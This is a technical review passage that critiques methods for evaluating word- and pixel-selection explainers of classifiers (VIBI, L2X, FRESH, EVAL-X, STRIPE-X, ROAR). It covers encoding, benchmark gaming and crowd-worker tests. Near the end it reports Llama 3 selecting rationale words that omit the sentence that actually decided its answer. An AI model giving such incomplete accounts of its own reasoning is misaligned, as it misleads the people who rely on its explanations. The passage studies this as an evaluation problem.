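Bang and colleagues tested VIBI on a network that classifies IMDB reviews with 87 per cent accuracy. The table gives fidelity in per cent. The last two columns use only the selected words, with all other words set to zero. The L2X and VIBI columns before them use the soft weights from training, which give the other words small nonzero weights.

| Selection | Gradient | LIME | SHAP | L2X | VIBI | L2X, rest zeroed | VIBI, rest zeroed |
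|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 38.7 | 72.7 | 49.5 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Five single words | 41.9 | 75.6 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| One group of five words | 42.4 | 29.0 | 49.7 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 60.1 | 63.2 |
| Three groups of five words | 41.4 | 67.9 | 49.1 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 69.4 | 66.0 |

With soft weights, VIBI leads L2X by at most 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. With the unselected parts of the input set to zero, it leads in three rows and trails by 3.4 points in the fourth. The scores are also the best of three runs for each method. Bang and colleagues credit the penalty for VIBI's better results, but their supplementary results give little support for this. On five single words, VIBI's score varies between 64.0 and 66.6 with no clear trend as β, the penalty's weight, rises from 0.001 to 100. A 100,000-fold increase ought to have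 a larger effect if the penalty were responsible for the better results.

Zeroing the unselected words lowers the scores of L2X and VIBI by 8.7 to 17.5 points, so some of the soft score must have come from words that the selector was supposed to leave out. But the second model was also trained on soft weights, so fully zeroed text again differs slightly from its training inputs, and the original objection still applies, though less strongly.

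The comparison with the other explainers is even weaker. Bang and colleagues scored LIME and SHAP with the weighted sum that each fits to a single review, and the gradient method with a similar formula, but they scored L2X and VIBI with a neural network trained on the whole collection. The scores therefore reflect differences between the second models as much as differences between the selected words. The gradient method's score of 38.7 shows how much the second model can matter. There are only two labels, so reversing every guess would have raised the score to 61.3. The selected sentences did carry information about the prediction, but the formula tended to turn it into the wrong label.

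### The same words in two models

A fairer comparison is to give the same words to both the original model and a newly trained one. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) did this with ten words from each IMDB review, and also trained a model on the leftover words. The figures are the percentage of reviews on which each model gave the original label.

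| Explainer | Original model, selected words | New model, selected words | New model, leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 85.6 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| LIME | 89.8 | 88.5 | 83.0 |
| SHAP | 50.2 | 50.2 | 99.5 |
| L2X | 89.2 | 89.1 | 83.8 |
| VIBI | 90.8 | 90.1 | 82.6 |
| MEED, the paper's own explainer | 98.5 | 98.7 | 81.8 |
| MEED without its rival network | 78.3 | 99.3 | 94.4 |

For the first five explainers, the two models differ by little more than a point at most, so the out-of-distribution problem had almost no effect on the average scores for these reviews. It could still matter for other models. In the same paper's test on pictures of clothing, the original network recovered its own label from the gradient method's 64 chosen pixels only 58.6 per cent of the time, while a new network recovered it 93.7 per cent of the time. But another new network recovered it 95.5 per cent of the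 time from the pixels that the method had rejected. A network can learn to recover the label from almost any large enough part of the picture, so the 93.7 per cent score is no evidence that the method chose well.

The most worrying result is in the last row of the table, where MEED was trained without its rival network. MEED receives the original model's label along with the review, and the rival is trained to recover that label from the words MEED leaves out. When Liang and colleagues removed the rival, the new model recovered the label almost every time, but the original model failed on more than a fifth of the reviews. The likely reason is encoding, in which the choice of words signals the label regardless of their meaning. A researcher who saw only the new model's score would have preferred this version to the full one.

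### Retraining with the important parts removed

Hooker and colleagues reversed the procedure in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the parts of every input in the dataset that an explainer ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. They repeat this with increasingly large deletions, doing five training runs for each size. If accuracy falls, the deleted parts contained information that the new model couldn't find elsewhere. ROAR is similar to comprehensiveness with retraining added, but it measures accuracy on the task rather than agreement with the original model.

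A flat accuracy curve is harder to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With three explainers, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Those pixels may have been unimportant to the original network, or it may have used them and the new network learned to classify the images from the remaining ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

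This gives an advantage to explainers that mark whole regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. This bias appeared in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where one explainer scored slightly below two others with smoother maps but caught up when the researchers smoothed its maps too. Smoothing adds no information about the network, but neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so deleting a blurred patch probably removes both the pixel that mattered and the neighbours that could substitute for it.

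The test also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight explainers at five levels of deletion with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs. This was too much computation to do on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, so the researchers used CIFAR-10 instead.

Redundancy is just as common in text. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", a model retrained without "superb" will learn to use "wonderful". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapt ROAR to this problem. Their Recursive ROAR masks some of the top-ranked words, retrains the model and runs the explainer on the new model before masking more. If the new model has switched to "wonderful", a good explainer should now rank that word at the top, and the next round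 will remove it. The explainer passes if accuracy falls further than it does with random masking.

They ran this test with four explainers on eight datasets and two kinds of model, a recurrent network with attention and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Contrary to earlier evaluations, an explainer's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so a ranking of explainers from one dataset may not hold on another. Because the model is retrained each round, each round also explains a different model. Researchers can use Recursive ROAR to learn whether an explainer tends to work on models of this kind, but they can't use it to confirm that "superb" was the word that mattered to the original model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the repeated ranking but avoids retraining by using a model already trained on masked text, so every round explains the same model.

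### A classifier that receives only the extract

If we can only be sure about the second model's behaviour, one answer is to use that model to make the predictions. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) do this with FRESH, described in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They train one model on full texts and use it only to score the words, by attention or by gradients. An extractor then keeps the top-scoring words or the best continuous passage. Finally, they train a new classifier on these extracts and the correct labels, and users receive this classifier's predictions.

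Jain and colleagues call the extracts faithful by construction, since the final classifier has no other text to work from. That is true, but only of the final classifier. The extract may misrepresent the model that supplied the scores, and FRESH doesn't require those scores to be faithful. Jain and colleagues also concede that the method doesn't readily show why it chose a particular extract or how the classifier used it. A user who sees a 200-word extract, for example, knows only that the reason for the prediction is somewhere in it.

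They used the F1 score to measure how much worse the classifier did without the rest of the text. F1 combines the share of a label's cases that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.94 with 30 per cent of the text, against 0.95 for a model with all of it. On news articles, it scored 0.91 with 20 per cent, against 0.94. The score fell further on single sentences from film reviews, from 0.90 to 0.81, but these average 17 words, so 20 per cent leaves only about three. These results are for words chosen by attention. The paper gives no F1 score for a classifier trained on random extracts, so we can't tell how much of the 0.94 is due to the choice of words.

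Jain and colleagues also asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict the labels of 100 film reviews from continuous passages. The workers were right on 92 per cent of the reviews with FRESH's passages and 84 per cent with random ones. On 100 reading-comprehension questions, the figures were 69 and 65 per cent.

An earlier design by Lei and colleagues trains the extractor and the classifier together, but its results were unstable. Over five runs on the film sentences with words chosen individually, its F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for FRESH with attention. A fidelity score from a single run of a jointly trained pair might therefore reflect luck as much as the quality of the extracted words.

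A classifier trained on extracts can outperform a model that has the full text. Paranjape and colleagues trained one on evidence marked by human annotators for the yes/no questions in BoolQ. It scored an F1 of 85.9 out of 100, while a similar model with the full context scored 65.6. The marked sentences clearly contain the answers, but the full-text model evidently didn't use them well. If we offered those sentences as an explanation of the full-text model's predictions, the second classifier's high score would be misleading.

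### Explanation as communication

The more capable the second model, the more it can make of a poor explanation. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore keep it simple on purpose. They treat an explanation as a message from an explainer to a "layperson", which in most of their experiments is a linear model that adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. Their score, the communication success rate, is

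CSR = (1/N) × Σ 1[C(x) = L(m)]

where C(x) is the classifier's label for text x, m is the message about that text, L(m) is the layperson's label and N is the number of texts. The formula has the same form as post-hoc accuracy, with the layperson in place of the original model. These are the rates in per cent for four explainers of the same kind of classifier:

| Explainer | Film reviews (10 words) | News topics (10 words) | Yelp reviews (10 words) | Sentence pairs (4 words) |
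|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Gradient | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Erasure | 92.2 | 97.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Attention | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |

Erasure zeroes the word with the most attention, reruns the classifier and repeats until it has enough words. It does almost as well as attention throughout, and the gradient method trails both. But the CSR for randomly chosen words varies so much across datasets that a method's CSR means little without that baseline. Ten random words from a news article recover its topic 92 per cent of the time. On the sentence pairs, where the label depends on whether one sentence follows from the other, the layperson receives all of one sentence and a few words from the other. It reaches about 74 per cent without those few words, so attention's 78.7 per cent is a small gain.

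Treviso and Martins found that the rate rises at first as they add words to the message and then begins to fall. If the message in a single-text task contains the whole text, the layperson learns nothing from it about what the classifier relied on. The rate then measures only how often two separate classifiers agree, which can be high simply because both are usually right.

They also trained an explainer and a layperson together to maximise success. Joint training could produce a code in which, for example, "the" means Positive. To prevent this, they banned very common words from the messages and hid the classifier's label from the explainer most of the time. On 200 film reviews, the new explainer's messages averaged 2.7 words, and the linear layperson recovered 98.5 per cent of the labels, compared with 93.0 per cent from five words chosen by attention. People also did well at recovering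 the labels from the new explainer's messages.

On the sentence pairs, training the explainer with the linear model raised the model's success from 76.5 to 93.5 per cent. When people replaced the linear model, success fell from 72.0 per cent with words chosen by attention to 58.0 per cent with the trained explainer's words. Banning common words can't prevent this, because an uncommon word can serve as a signal just as well.

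### Explanation as teaching

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues train a student model to imitate the model under study, called the teacher. The student trains on texts, the teacher's outputs and explanations of those outputs. It then predicts the teacher's outputs on new texts without explanations, so the explanations cannot give away the answers. Their value is the student's improvement over one trained without them. If, hypothetically, students match the teacher on 80 per cent of new texts when trained without explanations and 86 per cent when trained with them, the explanations are worth six points.

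Among the methods that Pruthi and colleagues compared for producing explanations automatically, attention helped students most, which agrees with Treviso and Martins. But the ranking could depend on how the student learns from a heat map. One kind of student learns to predict the explanation as well as the label. Another learns to place its own attention on the words that the explanation marks, and this kind benefited more, especially when training examples were scarce. Attention weights may well be especially suited to this second kind of student. Pruthi and colleagues report that the differences between explanation methods were moderately to highly consistent when they varied the set-up, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

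The student may also learn to do the task without learning how the teacher makes its predictions. If the teacher is right on 90 per cent of reviews, a student that always gives the true label will agree with it 90 per cent of the time. An explanation that marks "superb" and "dull" could therefore help a weak student agree with the teacher more often, even if the teacher relied on something else, such as the length of the review. One way to check would be to score the student separately on the texts the teacher gets wrong, where the true label differs from the teacher's prediction.

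*Learning to Scaffold* (2022), by Fernandes and colleagues, optimises the explanations themselves for teaching a student model. This is a reasonable way to make useful explanations, but it makes the student's progress both the training target and the test, as fidelity is for L2X. A fairer test would give the explanations to a different kind of student that played no part in producing them.

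## Proofs and built cases in which a high score explains nothing

When researchers train an explainer together with the model that receives its selections, the selections can become a code for the label, which is called encoding. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give a clear example in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, using MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They trained L2X with six limits on how many of an image's 784 pixels it could select, then kept the smallest limit at which accuracy stayed within 5 per cent of that of a network given the whole image. That limit was one pixel, from which L2X's second model identified the right digit 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 per cent for the network given all 784.

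The value of a single pixel is not enough to tell ten digits apart. The selector, which receives the whole image, had in effect classified the digit itself and then picked a pixel whose position encoded the answer. This explanation scores almost perfectly on the second model's accuracy, but it doesn't show which strokes distinguish a 7 from a 1.

### Why joint training rewards a code

Jethani and colleagues analyse L2X's objective with a penalty added for larger selections. Training then maximises

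E[log Q(Y | X_S) − λR(S)]

where R(S) is the penalty for selecting the features S, λ is its weight and Q is again the second model's estimate of the label's probability. Their first lemma has three conditions. The input must fully determine the label, there must be no more classes than features, and every extra feature must raise the penalty. The best possible selector then picks at most one feature from each input.

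The proof relies on counting patterns. With D features, a selector can display D + 1 patterns by selecting either one feature or none. If there are at most D classes, each class can have its own pattern. The selector classifies the full input and displays the pattern for that class, and the second model reads the class from the pattern. The second model is then right every time with full confidence, so no other pair can do better on the first term, and any selector that picks more features incurs a larger penalty. For the digit images, which have 784 pixels, there are 785 such patterns, and the code needs only ten. L2X has a fixed limit on the number of features instead of a penalty, but looking for the smallest limit that preserves accuracy has the same effect.

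The lemma describes the optimum, which training may never reach. On the digits, a related selector called INVASE picked much the same pixels whatever the digit was, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation. The lemma also does not prove that the one feature must be a code. If every review contained a single word that determined the verdict, selecting that word would be optimal too, but the objective would not favour it over a code.

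A selector could encode the sentiment of film reviews in punctuation by returning a comma whenever a review is positive and a full stop whenever it is negative. "Long, loud and badly lit, but I loved every minute." becomes "," and "The jokes, like the sets, fall apart." becomes ".". The second model only has to learn what the two marks mean, and its fidelity can reach 100 per cent. Excluding punctuation would not help, because the selector could instead return the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. But the original classifier never learned the code. It would probably give both marks the same default label, so post-hoc accuracy would be low even though fidelity is high.

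Jethani and colleagues prove in a further lemma that the encoding also works when the input doesn't fully determine the label. The selector then has to encode a probability instead of a class, which takes more patterns. A 231-word review offers 26,797 ways to select two words or fewer, enough to encode the probability of Positive to four decimal places.

### Features that decide which other features matter

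A selector can also leave out something important while everything it selects looks sensible. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could use the troponin value to choose which image to show, without ever showing the value itself. The second model doesn't need the value, because the type of image it receives already shows whether troponin was abnormal.

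Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature in this example, because it only determines which other features matter. Their second lemma concerns labels that follow a decision tree, with a different set of features at the end of each branch. If every extra feature raises the penalty, the optimal selector leaves out the features that only determine the branch. The proof compares a selector that shows the whole path through the tree with one that shows only the features at the end. Both allow perfect modelling of the label, since each final set identifies its branch, but the shorter selection incurs a smaller penalty.

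Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with eleven random numbers per case. The sign of the eleventh number decided which of the others determined the label. L2X selected the eleventh number in 24 to 62 per cent of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47 per cent. Both figures should be zero at the optimum. They attribute INVASE's selections to incomplete training and L2X's to a limit that left room for extra features.

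This failure is harder to notice than a punctuation code because a doctor who sees only the heart scan has relevant evidence and no sign that the troponin value is missing.

### An evaluator trained on random selections

Retraining a model on the selector's own output, as ROAR and most fidelity tests do, lets the new model learn the selector's code. Jethani and colleagues propose an evaluator that never trains on those selections. EVAL-X learns to

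maximise E[log q(y | m(x, r))]

where x is an input, y its label and r a separate coin flip for each feature. The function m(x, r) masks every feature whose coin lands tails, and q is the probability that the evaluator gives to the label. To explain a model rather than the data, researchers can use the model's outputs as the labels.

The coin flips are independent of the input, so the pattern of masks carries no information about the label. For example, a comma stays unmasked in half of the reviews that contain one, whether they are positive or negative. The coin flips also make every subset of features equally likely, so the objective averages over all subsets and is highest when q matches the true frequency of each label given the features in each subset. An ideal EVAL-X that received only a comma would return roughly the overall share of positive reviews, so the punctuation code would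 score no better than chance.

Jethani and colleagues also trained a selector, REAL-X, with a second model that learns from random masks in the same way. Its selections included the eleventh number in every artificial case. On the digits, they compared each selector's accuracy with its own second model and with EVAL-X (in per cent):

| Selector | With its own second model | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
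| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

With ten digits, 11.4 per cent is close to guessing, so EVAL-X detects the one-pixel code. REAL-X's lead is less impressive than it looks, because its second model is trained with the same objective as the evaluator.

The argument for EVAL-X also assumes that the evaluator is accurate on every subset. Jethani and colleagues checked this on the artificial data by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of eleven features. EVAL-X's scores were slightly too low, but they ranked the selectors in nearly the same order (L2X and INVASE swapped places on one dataset). This accuracy is much harder to achieve on reviews. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each word during training, about 115 words of a 231-word review remain, and the chance that ten or fewer remain is less than one in 10⁵⁰. An evaluator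 trained this way has practically never received a ten-word selection, so the out-of-distribution objection applies again, and a low score might reflect encoding or just unfamiliar input. Drawing a different masking rate for each text, as Madsen and colleagues do for Steerling-8B, should reduce the problem.

In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) show that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are all versions of one statistical model, and they attribute much of the trouble to how these methods fill the gaps left by unselected features. If every gap contains a zero, the second model's input reveals which features the selector chose. Senetaire and colleagues instead fill each gap several times with plausible values drawn from a generative model and average the predictions. For a review, this would mean writing new words around the selected ones, which would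 make it hard for the second model to distinguish a comma the selector chose from one the generator added. Filling the gaps with generated values led to more reasonable selections in their experiments on data with known answers.

### Raising ERASER's scores with the same explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) studied sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which don't require training a second model. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. They did not change the explainer, only how the classifier behaved on texts with words missing.

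They put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. Its main part is a detector, a BERT model trained to recognise whether an input is a full text, the words selected for a particular label, or the text with those words removed. For two labels, that makes five cases. The wrapper passes a full text to the original classifier and returns its answer. If it detects the words selected for Positive, it returns Positive with a confidence of 1. If it detects a positive review with those words removed, it gives Positive a confidence of 0 and assigns all its confidence to another label.

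Suppose the classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on a full review. A perfect detector would then produce a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0 = 0.95 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, the best possible scores for that review. Hsia and colleagues selected the top 10 per cent of tokens in each text. These are their results on ERASER's film reviews, with sufficiency converted back to ERASER's original sign, so that lower is better:

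| Explainer | Comprehensiveness, before | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, before | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score on the full reviews was 92.4 out of 100 with and without the wrapper. Sufficiency changed little for the three explainers because it was already good. Comprehensiveness rose so much that random words in the wrapped classifier scored far better than LIME in the ordinary one. Attention also moved from last of the three explainers to first. On BoolQ, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients from 0.03 to 0.73.

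On some other datasets, the detector mistook full texts for fragments often enough to affect the predictions. On FEVER with a gradient explainer, F1 fell from 90.7 to 89.2. Hsia and colleagues also claim that the wrapper leaves the explanations of full texts unchanged. This is plausible for attention, which the explainer takes directly from a run on the full text. It is less clear for LIME, which sends the model thousands of copies of the text with words missing. The explanation would stay the same only if the detector treated all of those copies as full texts.

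The wrapper proves that a classifier's behaviour on fragments need not reflect how it handles whole texts. It doesn't prove that existing scores are inflated, since ordinary classifiers contain no such detector. The method requires control of both the classifier and the explainer, so a benchmark that supplies a fixed classifier would prevent it. A random baseline would also expose it in most cases. Removing a random tenth of a film review normally makes almost no difference to the prediction, so a comprehensiveness of 0.65 for random words should make readers suspicious.

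### Two schemes that pass EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues then built explanations that used nothing about the classifier except its predicted label. Their first scheme counts how often each word appears in training reviews with each label. If the classifier predicts Positive, the scheme returns the words in the review that are most typical of positive reviews compared with negative ones. Hsia and colleagues counted a scheme as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10 per cent below the classifier's 92.5 per cent.

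A single word gave 61.5 per cent and five words gave 77.6, so EVAL-X detected both. Ten words gave 83.7 per cent, just above the cut-off. This figure varied by about five points between evaluators trained with different random seeds. Twenty words gave 89.4 per cent and a hundred gave 92.4, almost the same as the classifier.

In the other scheme, someone with a copy of the evaluator, EVAL-X, tries the words of a review one at a time until one makes it return the predicted label. If every review contains such a word, one word per review is enough to match the classifier's accuracy. To do this without a copy, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and chose words by majority vote, which passed the accuracy test with 50 or more tokens. The same search would work against post-hoc accuracy, because an explainer could try single words on the original classifier until one reproduced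 the label and then report that word as the reason.

The word-counting scheme is a less damaging counterexample than it first appears, because EVAL-X can still give a reasonable answer about the label. If the scheme returns "superb" and "moving" for a positive review, those words are evidence that the review is positive, and EVAL-X should recover the label from them. But EVAL-X can still be a poor test of faithfulness. The words are poor evidence of how the classifier reached its prediction, because the scheme would return the same ones for any classifier that gave the same label.

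### A formal definition of encoding

The disagreement over EVAL-X is partly about what counts as encoding, and Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a definition. Let v be the positions that an explainer selects, x_v the words there, and E_v an indicator that is 1 when the explainer selects exactly those positions. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

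P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v)

In words, a reader who already knows which words are in those positions learns more about the label by learning that the explainer chose them. For example, a comma after the first word of a review reveals almost nothing about the label, but the explainer's choice of that comma reveals it completely.

The definition also covers words that look like evidence. In a version of one of their examples, a review reads, "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explainer might read the whole review, find it negative because of "not great", and select "terrible" as the more negative word. It would have selected something else if the film had been good, so the choice of "terrible" reveals the verdict on the film even though the word describes the day. Hsia and colleagues' word-counting scheme can encode in the same way.

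Puli and colleagues prove that encoding can occur only if the selected words leave some doubt about whether the explainer would have selected them, and resolving that doubt gives information about the label. This suggests that encoding can be ruled out by removing the doubt. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, describe a selector by Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) that chooses features one at a time and sees only those it has already chosen. Anyone who has the selected words could retrace every choice, so the choices add no information to the words. The drawback is that the selector must start without having read the text.

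For EVAL-X, Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding explanation can reach the highest possible score. Hsia and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they measured accuracy, while the proof concerns log-probability, which also depends on the evaluator's confidence. The proof also assumes an evaluator without errors. Puli and colleagues construct a faulty evaluator that gives a perfect score to an explanation made of pure noise.

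A bigger limitation is that explanations are usually too short to reach the highest score, and below it an encoding explanation can win. Their example has three fair coin flips, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label copies a nine times out of ten, and if c is 0, it copies b nine times out of ten. One explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, which conceals c. Given only that a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. Given that the explainer chose to show it, the probability is 0.9. EVAL-X uses the 0.7, so this explainer's average score is

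0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3 ≈ −0.44

An explainer that always shows a can't encode anything, but its score is only 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 ≈ −0.61. ROAR does worse still as a test, since it gives the encoding explainer a perfect score. Once the shown coin is gone, the other two carry no information about the label. (Puli and colleagues report the same failure for FRESH, but they describe it as a test of the words left out, whereas Jain and colleagues' classifier receives the words that the extractor keeps.)

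REAL-X, a selector designed to avoid encoding, still encoded when it could show only one of four patches. Puli and colleagues tested it on composite pictures in which a colour determined whether the upper or the lower animal photograph supplied the label, cat or dog. For every picture in the dataset, REAL-X showed the photograph that supplied the label and left out the colour.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

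STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × E[I(E_v; y | x_v)]

The second term is the average mutual information between the explainer's choice and the label once the selected words are known. It is zero if the explanation doesn't encode. An explanation that doesn't encode can't score below −H(y), the score for guessing from the overall frequencies of the labels. For two equally common labels, −H(y) is −0.69. With a large enough α, every encoding explanation scores below −H(y). On the composite pictures, the explanation that concealed the colour scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, and the one that always showed the same patch scored −0.61. Under STRIPE-X the scores were −0.87 and −0.61, which reversed the ranking.

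The proof requires a larger α when there is less encoding. Puli and colleagues use α = 20 throughout. For two equally common labels, the proof then guarantees detection only if the mutual information exceeds about 0.035 (0.69 divided by 20). Estimating the mutual information requires another trained model, which can be wrong in the same ways as the evaluator.

Explanations without encoding also probably shouldn't always rank above explanations with it. An explainer that always returns the first word of a review doesn't encode. STRIPE-X is meant to rank it above an explainer that finds the decisive adjective but omits the phrase that made it decisive, though many readers would reasonably prefer the second explainer.

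### Explainers that nobody trained for the score

LIME, SHAP and gradient methods can't develop a code because they have no second model to develop it with. They would select a comma for positive reviews only if commas affected the classifier's output, and then the comma would be a correct explanation. Trained selectors could develop a code, but whether they have must be checked. In Liang and colleagues' test, the original classifier recovered its label from L2X's words as often as a newly trained model did. If L2X had been using a punctuation code, the original classifier would have recovered the label less often than the new model.

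An explainer can leave out control flow features even if it wasn't trained for a score. We can apply SHAP to the three coins, with the probability of the predicted label as the model's output. If a is 1, b is 0 and c is 1, the predicted label is 1, and the Shapley values are 0.3 for a, −0.1 for b and 0.2 for c. The highest-scoring coin is a whenever c is 1 and b whenever c is 0, so keeping only that coin reproduces the encoding explainer exactly. SHAP gave c a substantial score, but cutting the list to one coin removed it. Keeping two coins would solve the problem here.

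Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model with the same property. The highest attention weight falls on one of two inputs, depending on a third that the explanation leaves out. They also found the pattern in Meta's Llama 3, which they asked to judge made-up reviews and select the words it had relied on. Each review had the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt told Llama to include every word behind its choice. In this example, it selected only "hollow" without the reversal and only "resplendent" with it. On more than 70 per cent of the reviews, it gave the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 threshold. The reviews came from templates designed to contain a control flow feature,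 so the 70 per cent figure does not estimate how often this happens with ordinary reviews.

A selection can also score well without encoding anything and still be uninformative. Vandenhirtz and Vogt show that an evenly spaced mask can hide 80 per cent of an image's pixels with little effect on a classifier's performance. A mask that is the same for every image can't encode anything, and it would score close to the maximum on a perfectly estimated STRIPE-X, even though it would be the same whatever the classifier had relied on.

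## Asking crowd workers to name or predict the model's output

A second model can score perfectly by learning a code that uses punctuation to signal the label, but a person shown a single comma without training can't interpret it. Several papers therefore show people the selected words and ask them for the label. Human accuracy is the share of texts on which their answer matches the model's, much like post-hoc accuracy with a person in place of the second model. The out-of-distribution objection is also weaker here because people often read fragments, such as headlines and shopping lists.

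### Ten words from a film review

*Learning to Explain* introduced both L2X and the human accuracy measure. The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers the ten words that L2X had selected from each of 500 IMDB test reviews. They kept adjacent words together, as in "not good at all", and averaged the answers of several workers for each review. The workers agreed with the network's label on 84.4 per cent of the reviews, compared with a post-hoc accuracy of about 91 per cent. In the experiment with single sentences and a different network, the workers agreed on 77.4 per cent.

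The paper points out that 84.4 per cent is higher than people's accuracy on complete reviews, for which it cites a figure of 83.3 per cent from Yang and colleagues (2018). The data don't establish this. For 500 reviews, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.844 × 0.156 / 500) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 81.2 to 87.6 per cent. The 83.3 per cent is well inside that range. It also has a margin of its own, and it comes from a separate experiment.

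Even a real lead would not mean that ten words explain a review better than the whole text. Many reviews are mixed, for example praising the acting but criticizing the script. L2X keeps the words that convey the network's label, so it tends to drop the praise or the criticism, whichever contradicts that label. Workers who see only the remaining words have an easier question to answer.

The paper reports human accuracy only for words chosen by L2X, not for random words. Accuracy on random text can be high, as in the FRESH experiment, where it was 84 per cent, though the random passages there were probably much longer than ten words.

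### When workers answer "neutral"

Some lists of ten words express no opinion, and others contain as many positive words as negative ones. Workers labelled some of L2X's lists neutral, and the researchers counted those reviews as neither positive nor negative when they computed accuracy. That could mean that a neutral answer counts as a failure or that it is left out of the calculation, and the choice between the two can reverse a ranking of explanation methods.

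Bang and colleagues ran a similar test of VIBI, with five words from each review instead of ten. Five workers judged each review as positive, negative or neutral. All the workers held Mechanical Turk's Masters Qualification, which marks people with a strong record across many kinds of task. The test used 200 reviews for VIBI and 100 for each of three other explainers. The network had classified all of these reviews correctly. An answer counted as a success only if it matched the network's label, so neutral answers were failures. VIBI scored much higher than the other three. The table gives the full breakdown in per cent, and its last column leaves out the neutral answers.

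| Explainer | Same label as the network | Opposite label | Neutral | Same label, neutral left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 34.2 | 23.6 | 42.2 | 59.2 |
| LIME | 33.8 | 17.4 | 48.8 | 66.0 |
| L2X | 35.6 | 18.8 | 45.6 | 65.4 |
| VIBI | 44.7 | 33.1 | 22.3 | 57.5 |

If the neutral answers are excluded, VIBI falls from first to last. Workers shown its words chose a label more often, but they also chose the wrong label more often. Workers shown LIME's words chose the wrong label least often, but Bang and colleagues explain that LIME tends to select words such as "that", "the" and "is", which don't help a reader identify the label. If the researchers had made everyone guess, and half of the neutral answers had turned out right, all four explainers would have scored between 55 and 59 per cent.

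VIBI's lead is also less certain than the number of answers suggests, because the five answers about each review are not independent. If the workers nearly always agreed with each other, the margin of error on VIBI's 9.1-point lead over L2X would be almost 12 points. The explainers also got different sets of reviews. The network had labelled 58 per cent of the gradient method's reviews positive, compared with 43 per cent of LIME's.

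L2X scored 84.4 per cent in its own paper and 35.6 per cent here. This test used half as many words and a different network, and it apparently counted single answers rather than averages over several workers. Leaving out neutral answers closes only part of the gap, raising L2X to 65.4 per cent. Accuracy measured with crowd workers therefore means little outside the experiment that produced it.

The same problem arises in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, which presents an explainer called AIM. The 30 university students in its experiment each judged 50 IMDB reviews from ten words per review, once for each of three explainers. They didn't know which explainer had produced which list. The paper leaves neutral answers out of the accuracy and reports them separately. Multiplying the accuracy by the share of answers that were not neutral gives the approximate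 score with neutral answers as failures:

| Explainer | Neutral answers | Accuracy, neutral left out | Accuracy, neutral as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 8.4 | 90.1 | 82.5 |
| L2X | 12.2 | 83.0 | 72.9 |
| LIME | 19.2 | 84.1 | 68.0 |

AIM scores highest whether neutral answers are excluded or counted as failures. LIME beats L2X by about one point in the first case and trails it by about five in the second.

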